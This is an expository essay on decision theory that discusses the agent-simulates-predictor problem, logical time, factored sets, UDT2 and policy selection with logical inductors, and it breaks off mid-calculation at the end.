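The reader of Slepnev's 2011 post who thought ASP was badly posed had a formal reason. In the reader's framework, a decision theory takes a description of the world and returns a strategy, which specifies an action for each piece of information the agent might receive. The program that represents the world then receives the strategy and can run it many times, so it can contain a predictor, but it never has access to the decision theory that produced the strategy.

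This rule turns ASP into the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the agent receives no information before it chooses, it has only two strategies, "one-box" and "two-box". Even a predictor with very little computing power reads the strategy directly. A decision theory that compares the two strategies will therefore choose "one-box".

The reader also gave a test for well-posed problems. In a well-posed problem, it would make no difference if the agent could rewrite its own code after learning what the problem is but before the world program starts. ASP fails the test because the agent would turn itself into a program that always one-boxes.

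Without such a restriction, the reader argued, one could invent absurd problems, such as paying an agent a dollar if its source code is a prime number. Another participant considered that example harmless. The agent gets the same amount whatever it does, so a decision theory can correctly conclude that the choice does not matter.

The participants disagreed more seriously about whether anyone could enforce the restriction. Someone could copy the agent's code into the world program, rename every symbol and run the result inside several layers of simulated computers. The world's behaviour would then depend on the agent's reasoning in a way that might be impossible to detect. The reader answered that the programmer writes the world program before there is a strategy to copy. But the programmer can copy an agent's code without knowing what strategy it will produce, and agents do not choose what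 kind of world they live in.

The restriction fits bargaining particularly badly. People rarely get a complete list of what the other side would do in every situation. They infer what it will probably do next from its past behavior and a rough idea of how it thinks. The human in the numbers game reasons this way, and a rule against reasoning about decision theories would forbid this correct inference.

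The human in this game still differs from the predictor in the alphabet problem, which pays agents for their decision theory itself. The human uses the agent's theory as evidence of what the agent will write, and would treat an agent with a different theory the same way if its replies were the same. ASP's predictor is like the human as long as its reasoning reaches the right conclusion. This seems enough to reject the claim that ASP is badly posed, but it doesn't remove Leong's doubt about agents that are too complicated for the predictor to understand.

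### Learning from repeated play

Another answer to Leong's question defended the fairness of ASP by imagining a long series of such problems. The predictor is a logical inductor, and in each new problem both parties have enough computing power to work out what happened in all the earlier ones. If the agent follows a regular policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code. In the long run, the agent's payoffs therefore depend only on its policy.

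Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents with the mathematics of machine learning, discussed repeated play with Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, in the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy thought that decision theorists are wrong to take the agent's model of the world as given, because a real agent has to learn that the predictor is reliable, usually from repeated experience.

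She pointed out that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns from its rewards will come to one-box because it brings more money. Such an agent looks like it follows CDT, since it treats its actions as free causes of what happens next. But it learns a model in which taking one box makes the money appear.

Demski asked what would happen in a repeated ASP with a predictor much slower than the agent. He worried that the agent might never settle on one choice. While two-boxing, it would be tempted by a model on which one-boxing gets the large box filled, but once it was one-boxing, it would be tempted by a model on which the contents don't depend on its choice and taking the small box too would only add money.

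Kosoy's answer depended on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, a powerful agent can understand it completely. The agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box, so it will one-box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will learn to two-box.

She did not think this second result was a failure, because she had never been convinced that the purely logical form of ASP was fair. She had once joked about a "predictor" for the Prisoner's Dilemma that consists of a single instruction to defect and a note saying "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." The note does not affect the program's behavior. Demski agreed that a predictor could be so weak that an agent should ignore it, but he did not think this was true of every slow predictor.

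### Does an impatient agent want to two-box?

One-boxing against a predictor that learns from experience is an investment. The agent gives up $1,000 now to find a full box later. Demski asked what would happen if the agent discounted the future so steeply that the investment wasn't worthwhile.

With the usual payoffs, two-boxing is worthwhile only if the agent discounts the future extremely steeply. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Two-boxing then gains $1,000 in the present round and costs $1,000,000 in the next, so the agent must value a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the rounds would have to be about 142 years apart.

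Kosoy held that such an agent should two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. If it could make a commitment that the predictor could see, it would take both boxes now and commit to one-boxing next time.

Demski compared this to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of impatience in which people make plans and then abandon them when the time comes. The agent wishes it were the sort of agent that one-boxes, but it takes both boxes whenever it meets the predictor. Demski did not think the agent's values explained this. To show why, he let the agent and the predictor think before the first round. The predictor, a logical inductor with access to the agent's source code, has learned from similar cases in mathematics and is likely to be right about the agent's first choice.

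In this version, an agent that predictably one-boxes gets $1,000,000 in the first round, and one that predictably two-boxes gets $1,000. Both payments arrive at the same time, so even extreme impatience is no reason to prefer the smaller one. The steep discounter loses $999,000 by two-boxing in the round it cares about most.

A similar difficulty arises without steep discounting if the agent knows which encounter will be its last. In that encounter it has no future reward to protect, so it two-boxes, and even a slow predictor can foresee this. Its choice in the previous round therefore can't affect the last prediction, so it has no reason to one-box there either, and the same reasoning may apply to many earlier rounds.

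Kosoy replied that the impatient two-boxer does better than any agent that sometimes one-boxes, because the first round matters most. Demski accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is random or fixed in advance, as in his original description of the case. Kosoy's argument doesn't apply to a predictor that gets the first round right by reasoning.

She also doubted that one could assume both that the agent is far more powerful than the predictor and that the predictor is likely to be right, since the agent could compute the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. He seems to be right about an agent that wants only money.

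Kosoy also asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. If it had learned this by meeting many similar predictors, it would also have learned to one-box. Demski suggested that the agent could learn by practising on smaller problems in its head. It might notice that it does better in some of them by deciding early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. If it noticed this too late, two-boxing would probably be the best it could do.

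Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched a learning agent that might behave this way. The agent can run programs on an attached computer. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate the agent's action. It succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computation for the predictor to reproduce, in which case the predictor may expect the worst.

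The agent considers hypotheses that describe only part of its surroundings, and judges each by the payoff it guarantees. One hypothesis is that if the agent runs no computation-heavy programs and takes one box, that box will be full. In Newcomb's problem, this guarantees $1,000,000 a round. The agent might also learn exactly how the predictor's answer depends on the agent's internal state. But that hypothesis doesn't specify what the state will be, so it guarantees only $1,000 and doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The agent therefore learns to one-box and to avoid running computation-heavy programs. It needs many rounds to learn this, however, so the sketch does not cover an agent that meets a predictor only once.

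## Can decisions be ordered by what depends on what instead of by the clock?

Demski suggested that an agent might do better by deciding early, by which he meant settling its choice at a point in its reasoning that the predictor can still follow. The agent cannot decide first by the clock, because the predictor fills the box before the agent starts to think.

### Logical time

*Logical time* orders decisions by what depends on what instead of by the clock. Demski explained the idea in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). He traced the term to a conference call but did not remember who had used it first.

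His first example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, works through a continuation that ends in defeat, and leaves the bishop where it is. The player only imagines the losing game, but the actual move depends on how that game turned out, so the actual game is later in logical time than the imagined one.

Another example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent stranded in the desert gets a lift only if the driver believes it will pay on reaching the city. In Demski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. Ekman has learned from other people's faces who keeps their promises, and he can apply this to the agent because its mind resembles theirs. Demski places the general fact linking faces to behaviour much earlier in logical time.

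On this picture, an agent that tries to predict something is trying to come later than it in logical time. Two agents that try to predict each other compete to be later, although in a game like Chicken being earlier can be an advantage.

Demski offered logical time as an informal aid to intuition and warned readers not to take it too seriously. He wasn't interested in attempts to define it, except as part of a formal theory of logical causality, which is much the same as logical dependence. He thought logical time added nothing formally, because any picture of it is already a picture of what depends on what. One reader found "logical" an odd word for it and preferred "functional". Demski liked the paradox in the original name, because logical truths are timeless but any system for proving them has to prove some before others.

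Scott Garrabrant had already used a similar ordering to ask when an agent should use probabilities. He imagined the world as a network with arrows from each fact to the facts it influences, and the agent as one point in the network. The agent observes the facts in its past, which have a path leading to it, and controls the facts in its future, which it has a path to. He called all other facts "space-like separated" from the agent, a term physicists use for events too far apart for either to affect the other.

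He argued that ordinary probability suits only these separated facts. The agent already knows what it has observed. For facts it controls, the usual arguments for probability fail, because they depend on the agent's beliefs not affecting what is true. Consider the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." If the agent gives it a probability of 0.3, the sentence is true and 0.3 is too low. If the agent gives it 0.8, the sentence is false and 0.8 is too high.

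Garrabrant's "past" contains only facts that have affected which algorithm the agent runs or what it observes. This definition addresses the objection that detectives and historians are uncertain about the past. An unsolved murder that left no trace in the detective's evidence counts as separated, even if it happened years ago. If the evidence reveals part of a fact, Garrabrant would split the fact into an observed part and a separated part, though he was not sure that this is always possible.

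In the agent-simulates-predictor problem (ASP), the prediction seems to belong to both the agent's past and its future. It is in the past because the agent has computed it, and in the future because the predictor reached it by reasoning about how the agent decides.

### Ordering statements by the length of their proofs

In Demski's simple model of logical time, a program proves every theorem of some formal system, starting with those that have the shortest proofs. A statement's place in logical time is when the program proves it. To consider a different choice, an agent could hold fixed every theorem that comes before its decision and let the later ones vary.

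Ordering decisions by proof length works badly when the predictor has stronger axioms than the agent. Suppose the statement "the agent two-boxes" has a thousand-line proof in the predictor's system, but its shortest proof in the agent's system has 10^100 lines. The agent can prove what the predictor's program outputs in a few million lines. In the agent's system, the prediction therefore comes long before the decision, and the agent concludes that it cannot influence the prediction. Someone who knows both systems can see that the prediction depends on a proof about the agent, and that agents do better if they act as if they controlled the prediction.

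Demski describes this as logical time with two dimensions: the length of the proofs a reasoner can search and the strength of its axioms. The agent and the predictor can each be later than the other in one dimension. In LaVictoire's case, the agent is later in length because it can search longer proofs, and the predictor is later in strength because it reasons in ZFC, which is stronger than the agent's PA.

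A logical inductor that runs for long enough learns to predict what stronger formal systems would prove, so stronger axioms give a reasoner much the same advantage as more computing time. A single number, the inductor's running time, can therefore represent both axiom strength and computing time.

Mutual prediction is still possible with only one dimension, even though two reasoners cannot both have run for longer than the other, because an inductor does not have to run an agent to predict it. It can use what similar agents did in similar situations. If an agent eventually settles into a reliable pattern, an inductor that has run only briefly can learn the pattern and forecast agents with far more computing power. Demski reports that agents based on logical inductors end up playing something close to a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player acts on a signal, as drivers do at traffic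 lights, and none would gain by ignoring it.

Predicting early makes the predictor somewhat less accurate. Any method other than running the agent's whole computation might give the wrong answer, so the agent's final act always adds a little information that the predictor did not have. According to Demski, this breaks the loop, since the predictor is late enough to usually be right about the agent but too early to be certain.

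He thinks the same is true of proofs, where the risk is easier to overlook. A predictor that adopts stronger axioms to find shorter proofs takes the risk that those axioms are inconsistent. Few mathematicians worry that ZFC is inconsistent, but the agent that reasons in PA cannot rule it out.

A small chance of error explains how a predictor can predict an act before it happens, but the prediction still matters to the agent. If the predictor is right with probability p about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxers average $1,000,000 × p and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). One-boxers do better on average whenever p is above 0.5005, so even a predictor that is wrong two times in five gives an agent reason to care whether it is a one-boxer or a two-boxer.

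### Three orderings of the same problem

Suppose the predictor reasons for a million steps on Monday and then fills or empties the large box. On Tuesday, the agent uses a trillion steps to run the predictor's program and think about the result before it chooses.

By the clock, the prediction comes first. The agent holds the contents of the box fixed and takes both boxes.

The prediction still comes first if we order the two by computing time, because the predictor uses a million steps and the agent uses a trillion. But the agent's place in this order depends on how many steps it runs. An agent that returned "one-box" after a thousand steps would come before the prediction, even if it ran on Tuesday, because the predictor could run the agent's whole program on Monday.

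Ordering by dependence requires splitting the agent's decision into a rule and an act. The predictor reasons about the rule, so the rule comes before the prediction. The act comes after the prediction because it depends on the rule and, for some rules, on the prediction too. One such rule is "work out the prediction, treat it as fixed, and take whatever pays more". An agent that compares rules in this order supposes that the prediction depends on the rule. The predictor fills the box if the rule is always to one-box and leaves it empty if the rule is always to two-box.

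| Ordering | Sequence | What the agent holds fixed | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the clock | Prediction, then choice | The contents of the box | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| By computing time used | Prediction, then choice, if the agent thinks for a trillion steps | The contents of the box | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| By dependence | Rule, then prediction, then act | Only what does not depend on the rule | One box | $1,000,000 |

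The third ordering contradicts step 2 of Drescher's argument, the claim that a fact the agent has deduced stays the same whatever the agent supposes about its choice. A causal theorist can still accept the whole sequence, in which the agent's source code existed on Monday, the predictor reasoned about it, and the agent acted on Tuesday. The theorist would add that on Tuesday the agent can't choose its source code, just as it can't refill the box.

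A defender of logical time would answer that the rule, as well as being an event on Monday, is whatever the agent's computation returns for each case, and that the agent works this out by thinking on Tuesday. This answer is reasonable, but it is also the central claim of functional decision theory. Someone who rejected that claim before hearing about logical time has no new reason to accept it.

The ordering also gives the agent no method for finding out what depends on what. The agent would need to know how the prediction would differ under a rule it is not going to follow. *Embedded Agency* lists this kind of reasoning as an open problem. Logical time therefore mostly restates ASP, though in a form that suggests a procedure. If the rule comes first, the agent could try to choose the rule before doing the long computation, as policy selection requires.

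### Loops

Decisions can be ordered by dependence only if the dependence never runs in a circle. There is no circle when one program runs another as a subroutine and both finish, because two programs that each had to run the other to the end before returning an answer would never finish. Circles are possible when a predictor reasons about an agent, because it can reach a conclusion about the agent without running it.

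Circles also appear when physical and logical links are mixed. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box physically affect what the agent sees, and so what it does. The prediction depends logically on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and the prediction physically determines the contents.

One way to remove the circularity is to let logical facts influence physical events but never the reverse. The sum 6288 + 1048 determines what a calculator displays, but changing the calculator doesn't change the sum. In the transparent problem, the logical fact would be the agent's policy. The policy determines the prediction, the prediction determines the contents, and the contents and policy together determine the act.

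This remedy fails in ASP if the logical fact is the output of the agent's program. The agent computes the box's contents instead of seeing them, so the dependence is logical in both directions. The prediction depends on what the agent's program returns, and the program runs the predictor before it returns anything. One again has to separate the rule from the output, this time inside a single computation.

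If arrows meant only "implies", a circle of them would be harmless, because statements that imply one another are equivalent and we could treat them as a single fact. With an accurate predictor, "the predictor expects two-boxing" and "the agent two-boxes" are equivalent in this way. But the agent needs to keep them separate when it asks what would change if it chose differently.

Demski left open whether logical time can contain loops. He thought game theory already relies on them, since in a *Nash equilibrium* each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, as if each player had chosen after all the others. This reliance might show that loops are acceptable, or it might be a flaw in game theory.

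*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes four possible relations between two decisions A and B: neither player knows the other's choice, A can respond to B, B can respond to A, or each can respond to the other. The essay counts only the last as a loop. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would want to change its move after learning the other's, but neither has to know the other's move when choosing. Programs that can read each other's source code may have that information when they choose.

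Some of these loops are stable. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and two copies of it find the proofs they need and cooperate. A program the essay calls ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. When it plays a copy of itself, a proof that the copy will cooperate would make both defect, so in a sound system neither finds such a proof and both cooperate. It is then true that ContrarianBot cooperates with itself, but the program cannot prove it.

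Other loops have more than one stable result. RaifBot, a reversed FairBot, defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. It defects against its own copy, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because a proof that both will defect would make both defect. Mutual cooperation would have been just as consistent, so the order of dependence is not enough to choose between the two results. The essay concludes that a program for reasoning about other programs needs both the programs and a list of the possible results ranked by how desirable they are.

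### Garrabrant's attempt to remove the loops

Garrabrant wrote in *Saving Time* (2021) that a large part of his research aimed to save the concept of time from the causal loops that decision problems create. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the piece as a preamble to his formal work.

He thinks loops arise wherever there are agents. An agent chooses an action because of the consequences it expects, so the consequences seem to cause the action that produces them. In Newcomb's problem, one wants to say the decision comes before the boxes are filled, although it physically comes after. Someone who simulated every atom in the scene would see the boxes filled first. But those atoms also make up an agent, which should not choose as though it could not change anything.

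One response is to allow several kinds of "before", one for physics and one for each agent. Garrabrant thought this was right but insufficient. When two FairBots cooperate, each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's. Giving each program its own order would leave out the loop that explains why they cooperate.

His main hope was abstraction, because a simplified version of a thing can come before the detailed version. An agent's model of the consequences comes before its choice, and the consequences themselves come after. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the action comes before the boxes are filled, and the action itself comes after. For two FairBots, an abstract proof that they cooperate comes before either program runs in detail. Each case looks like a loop because we had treated the simplified and detailed versions as the same thing.

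Garrabrant set aside where logical time comes from and how an agent could learn it. He also found that the standard theory of causation, Judea Pearl's, which represents causes and effects as a graph, handles abstraction poorly. For example, the numbers in a list determine their average, so it is natural to draw an arrow from the numbers to the average. This puts the average, which is the simplified version, last, whereas Garrabrant wanted it first. One could draw a path from the average to the numbers instead, but then one could also add another copy of the average after the numbers and swap the two copies.

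Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show in *Factored space models* that some of the difficulty remains however the arrows are drawn. Suppose Z is the average of several numbers plus random noise. If we know the average, learning the individual numbers gives us no further information about Z. The numbers also determine the average, so if we know them, learning Z gives us no further information about the average. Any graph that showed both facts would also have to show Z as unconnected to either the numbers or the average, which is false.

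### An order based on shared ingredients

Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) replaces the graph with a list of basic factors. Each possible world corresponds to exactly one way of choosing a value for every factor. The *history* of a fact is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. A fact X is before a fact Y if every factor in X's history is also in Y's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains other factors.

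If the factors are two coin tosses, the history of "the first coin landed heads" contains only the first toss. The history of "the coins match" contains both, so the result of the first toss is strictly before the match. If one fact is a simplified version of another, the factors that determine the detailed version also determine the simplified one. The simplified version can therefore never be strictly later, which is the property Garrabrant wanted. Loops can occur only among facts with exactly the same history, which count as simultaneous.

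One can describe ASP this way with three factors: the agent's rule (R), whatever might make the predictor err (N), and any other detail that affects how the agent carries out its rule (D).

| Fact | History |
|---|---|
| The agent's rule | R |
| The prediction | R, N |
| The agent's act | R, N, D |

The act's history includes N because the act varies with the prediction under some rules, such as "do as predicted". So the order by dependence is the rule, then the prediction, then the act.

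Garrabrant's definition of observation also gives a sensible result here. An agent observes a fact if its choice shares no factor with the fact and would affect nothing the agent cares about if the fact were false. He notes that an agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem does not observe the contents of the box in this sense, because its choice is connected with them. In counterfactual mugging, the agent does not observe the coin, because what it would do when asked to pay affects what it receives if the coin lands the other way. In the description of ASP above, the prediction and the act share the factor R, so the agent has not observed the prediction, however carefully it computed it, and is not entitled to treat it as fixed.

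### Does the order cover every pair, and does it depend on the description?

The new order does not cover every pair of facts. The results of two separate coin tosses have no factor in common, so neither is before the other. This is harmless, since an agent that controls one result can ignore it when thinking about the other. Cases are harder when two histories overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose the only rules available in ASP are "always one-box" and "always two-box". The act then no longer varies with the prediction, and the act's history shrinks to R and D, while the prediction's history is still R and N. The prediction and the act are now connected but unordered, like the choices of two similar players in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

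The order also depends on which factors one treats as basic. Someone who orders events by the clock could make the contents of the box a factor and treat the act as determined by the contents and other factors. The contents would then be strictly before the act, and no rule would be before the contents. Both descriptions can reproduce a record in which 99% of the predictions were right, so one cannot tell from the record which is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues note that any distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, and may have many others. In the trivial model, all facts that vary are simultaneous.

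Statistics can sometimes favour one description. Garrabrant adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. The symbol is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. The number comes before bleenness if the factors are colour and number, but after it if the factors are colour and bleenness.

Factors have to be independent of each other. Suppose colour and number are independent and 60% of the symbols are 0s. Then 60% of the blue symbols are bleen, but only 40% of the green ones are. Colour and bleenness are therefore not independent, so they cannot both be factors. Colour and number give the better description. If exactly half of the symbols are 0s, then half of the symbols of each colour are bleen, and the statistics give no reason to prefer either description.

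This exact balance is a serious obstacle to applying the method to logical facts. Garrabrant and others had hoped to work out what depends on what in logic from the probabilities a logical inductor assigns. But an inductor assigns equal or nearly equal probabilities to many facts it cannot yet predict, such as remote digits of π. When four cases are equally likely, as with colour and number each split evenly, the method provides no reasonable way to choose the factors. Garrabrant thought factored sets were much closer than Pearl's graphs to revealing logical causality, but "still far from ready".

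Measures based on computation also depend on the description. Changing the axioms or notation of a formal system changes which theorems have short proofs. *Embedded Agency* points out that spurious proofs can also make an agent's choice depend on which proofs it looks at first.

This could mean that the order belongs to a method of solving the problem and not to the problem itself. A program that looks for a consistent combination of rule, prediction and act has to consider them in some sequence, but another program could find the same combination using a different sequence. Anyone who orders decisions by dependence therefore has to explain why one sequence should guide the agent's choice. For ASP, the best explanation is that the predictor reasoned about the agent's rule, which is a fact about how the prediction was made, not about how someone solves the problem.

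### Why a single game might count as a repeated one

Demski also claims that in logical time all games are iterated. An agent facing a new problem can work through smaller versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. The real game comes after these versions in logical time, just as the real chess game comes after the imagined one.

The agent can therefore use strategies for repeated games even if it plays only once. One such strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the "previous move" would be what the opponent did in a version where both players had thought for less time. Two agents that reason this way can cooperate.

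ASP can be extended to a series of games in which the predictor has a thousand steps, then two thousand, and so on, while the agent always has a thousand times as many. A predictor with a billion steps can compute some of the smallest games and see what the agent did in them. If the agent two-boxed, the predictor has reason to expect it to two-box in the current game.

According to the *folk theorem* of game theory, repeated play can support almost any outcome, including one where the players nearly always defect. Each player also has to learn from the other's behaviour while using its own behaviour to teach the other, and Demski knew of no satisfactory account of how to do both. Repeating the whole series would not help, because the result would just be a longer repeated game.

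A reader suggested playing a game many times without remembering earlier rounds, to learn the best way to play it once. Demski answered that a player without memory cannot learn. If the player's learning method keeps a record of earlier rounds instead, the method itself can play strategically. In Chicken, for example, it could test whether always driving straight teaches the other driver to swerve.

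In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove a precise version of the idea under special conditions. Two agents will play a game once. With probability p, a device first shows them a simulation of themselves in the same situation, including the device. The simulated agents may in turn watch a simulation, and so on. With probability 1 − p, the device shows nothing and the agents at that level must act immediately. Agents at every level see the results of all the simulations below them before they act, but only the real agents' moves determine the payoffs.

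This game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts p times as much as the one before. The deepest simulation, which finishes first, corresponds to the first round, and the real game to the last. If the first round is numbered 0, round k is the real one with probability p^k × (1 − p), which is also the weight of round k in the repeated game.

With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that both agents cooperate until they see a defection and always defect afterwards, and that the device refuses 1% of the time. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. If it is real and defects, it gets 3. In the other 99% of cases it is simulated, and its defection leads the real agents to defect and get 1 each. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, compared with 2 from cooperating.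 With these payoffs, cooperation is stable whenever p is at least one half.

Cooperation requires that the agents be uncertain whether they are real. If the device made only one simulation and the simulated agents had no device, anyone who saw a simulation would know they were real and would defect. The folk theorem also applies here, so the device can support unfair arrangements, such as one agent insisting on defecting against a cooperating opponent whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

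Kovarik and colleagues point out that their result does not depend on how one answers Newcomb's problem. An agent cooperates because another agent may observe its move and respond, and a causal theorist can accept that reason.

Demski's claim about logical time requires more than the ordinary effects of repetition. An agent in ASP knows that it is playing the real game and that it will receive no payoff from later games. Its action cannot give the predictor any information, because the predictor has looked only at smaller games. Demski reports that agents based on logical inductors learn from these smaller games but still consider only the payoff of their present decision, and do worse even on that decision. To do better, such an agent would have to treat its choice as also settling what similar agents do in the smaller games, which is a logical dependence.

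The players also need to have the same series of smaller games in mind. One reader of Demski's post, recounting the example that first motivated the idea, imagined a hitchhiker whom Ekman has just caught lying. To get a second chance, the hitchhiker must show that they have learned from earlier versions of the encounter, including one in which Ekman refused and the hitchhiker died, and that they will not change their mind during the drive. This would be easier if both had the same earlier versions in mind, but the reader saw no guarantee that two agents could agree on such a history or would want to.

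## Does choosing a policy before computing the prediction solve the problem?

If an agent's policy comes before the prediction in logical time, the agent could try to choose the policy before it runs the predictor's program. UDT 1.1 chooses its policy before it looks at its observations, but it can still compute the prediction while it compares policies. It then prefers to take both boxes.

UDT can set aside its observations by going back to its prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a logical inductor cannot set aside its computations in the same way, because its beliefs do not divide into a prior and later updates.

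In Garrabrant's example, an agent knows a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and chooses between 5 points and 10 points. A powerful predictor does not know b. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 if b had been 0. An agent that decides after learning b always takes the 10, because if b is 0 there is no reward to earn, and if b is 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done in the other case. So it never gets the reward. Before learning b, it would have wanted to commit to taking the 5 when b is 0. He compares this to poker, and to people who protect their secrets by behaving the same way when they have none.

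### Wei Dai's UDT2

Dai proposed UDT2 in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* in January 2011 to deal with his Prisoner's Dilemma between players with unequal thinking time. It changes UDT in two ways. The agent chooses among programs it could turn itself into, instead of among outputs or policies. It also treats the time it spends deciding as something that affects the result. Dai thought agents needed both changes anyway, the first to improve themselves and the second to use computing time efficiently.

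When the agent pauses in its reasoning, it chooses which program to become. For each program T it could become, it estimates the consequences of the statement "S, on input X, becomes T at time t", where S is its present code.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where player A has 10^100 computation steps and player B has vastly more, B can find out A's move and defect against it. Dai wanted A to turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates if and only if both turn into K within a time limit.

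Suppose A becomes K. If B also becomes K in time, both cooperate and get 2 each. If B does not, K defects, and B gets at most 1. B therefore does best by becoming K, even if it has already simulated A and knows that A became K. In the original game, B could compute A's move and then treat it as fixed. Here B can compute only that A has become K, whose move depends on what B does.

K has to finish within A's 10^100 steps, including its simulation of B. The time limit for B must therefore be less than 10^100 steps, so B must choose in a tiny fraction of the time it has. A UDT2 agent can do this because stopping early is one of its options. The plan also requires both players to choose the same program, or programs that recognise each other.

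UDT2 also handles the game in which two numbered copies must choose different options. Each copy rewrites itself as "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B", as long as it treats its own rewrite as evidence that the other copy will rewrite itself the same way. UDT 1.1 gets the same result, but only because it is defined to ignore its input until it has chosen a policy.

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem (ASP), the natural choice for a UDT2 agent that has not yet simulated the predictor is to become a program that always one-boxes. Dai said it was not yet clear how to formulate UDT2 precisely.

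### Policy selection

With logical inductors, decision theorists can describe precisely what an agent believes after a given amount of computation. The standard agent based on a logical inductor takes whichever action has the highest expected utility according to its latest beliefs. It also *explores*, occasionally taking a random action to learn what other actions would lead to.

Exploration misleads this agent in ASP. Suppose it usually one-boxes and finds the large box full. When it explores by two-boxing, the slower predictor cannot foresee this, so the box is still full and the agent gets an extra $1,000. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the agent learns that two-boxing always pays more and two-boxes more and more often, until it gets only $1,000 a round.

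*Predictable Exploration* describes the general difficulty. By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, but in Newcomb's problem it needs to know what happens when it acts predictably. If it could predict its own exploration, however, it would again lack reliable estimates for the actions it knew it would not take. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that explored by predictably cooperating would also encourage the other player to defect.

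The essay proposes exploring policies instead of actions, and letting an inductor that has run only briefly choose the policy. This inductor cannot predict its own exploration, but a predictor that runs for longer can.

Abram Demski developed the idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). Let P(n) be all the probabilities that the inductor assigns at stage n of its computation, and let f(n) be a much earlier stage, such as log n. Writing m for f(n), the agent first finds

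best(n) = the policy p with the highest value of E_m[ U(x), given that f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ]

and then takes the action

A(n) = what best(n) prescribes when its input is P(n).

On rare exploration rounds, it uses a random policy instead of best(n).

E_m is the expected value according to the inductor's beliefs at stage m, and U(x) is the agent's utility in decision problem x. The formula uses x because n may be too large for the inductor to have any beliefs about it at stage m. The inductor instead estimates how well each policy does in a problem x specified only by f(x) = m. The policy can use the true value of n later.

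Suppose f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n. In problem 1,048,576, which is 2^20, the agent chooses its policy at stage 20 and its action at stage 1,048,576.

A policy is a program that takes the later beliefs, P(n), as input. One policy is "Take the action with the highest expected utility according to P(n)", which reproduces the standard agent. Another is "One-box, whatever P(n) contains". The early reasoner can therefore leave most of the thinking to the later one, as long as the early reasoner decides how the results will be used.

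The list of available policies grows with n so that it eventually includes the best one. If the list grew too fast, the inductor's estimates for most policies would be unreliable, and the winner would often be a policy whose estimate was too high. Demski argues that slow enough growth prevents this, because a trader could then make money by betting that all the top policies were overrated. He did not work out how slow the growth has to be.

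### How policy selection gets the million

In Demski's version of ASP, the predictor runs an inductor up to stage g(n). That stage is earlier than n, so the agent can compute the prediction before it acts, but far enough after f(n) that the predictor can work out which policy the agent chose.

1. At stage f(n), the agent cannot yet compute the prediction. Its estimates indicate that a policy of one-boxing goes with a full box, so it chooses this policy.
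2. By stage g(n), the predictor can repeat the agent's choice of policy. It expects one-boxing and fills the box.
3. At stage n, the agent can compute the prediction and tell that the box is full. Its policy still prescribes one-boxing, so it gets $1,000,000.

The agent has the same information as the one in Drescher's argument, and can see that also taking the small box would get it another $1,000. It leaves the small box because it chose its policy while it still regarded the prediction as depending on that policy. If f(n) were late enough for the agent to compute the prediction before choosing its policy, it would choose to two-box.

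The best policy also depends on how the predictor decides whether to fill the box. Let q be the probability that the agent one-boxes, and suppose the predictor estimates q correctly.

**A cutoff at 95%.** If the predictor fills the box whenever q is at least 0.95, the agent can two-box 5% of the time without losing the million. With q = 0.95, its expected payoff is

0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,050.

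This is $50 more than the agent would get by always one-boxing. If q falls to 0.94, the box is empty and the expected payoff is $60. An agent unsure of the predictor's exact estimate should therefore keep q slightly above the cutoff, as Demski suggests.

The agent needs a source of randomness that the predictor cannot anticipate. It could use a statement like "the inductor gives this statement a probability below 0.95" and one-box when the statement is true. Traders would bet on the statement if its probability were lower than 0.95, because it would then be true, and against it if the probability were higher, because it would then be false. The probability therefore stays close to 0.95, and about 95% of such statements turn out to be true.

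**A proportional amount.** Suppose instead that the predictor puts $1,000,000 × q in the large box. The expected payoff is then

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q) = $1,000 + $999,000 × q,

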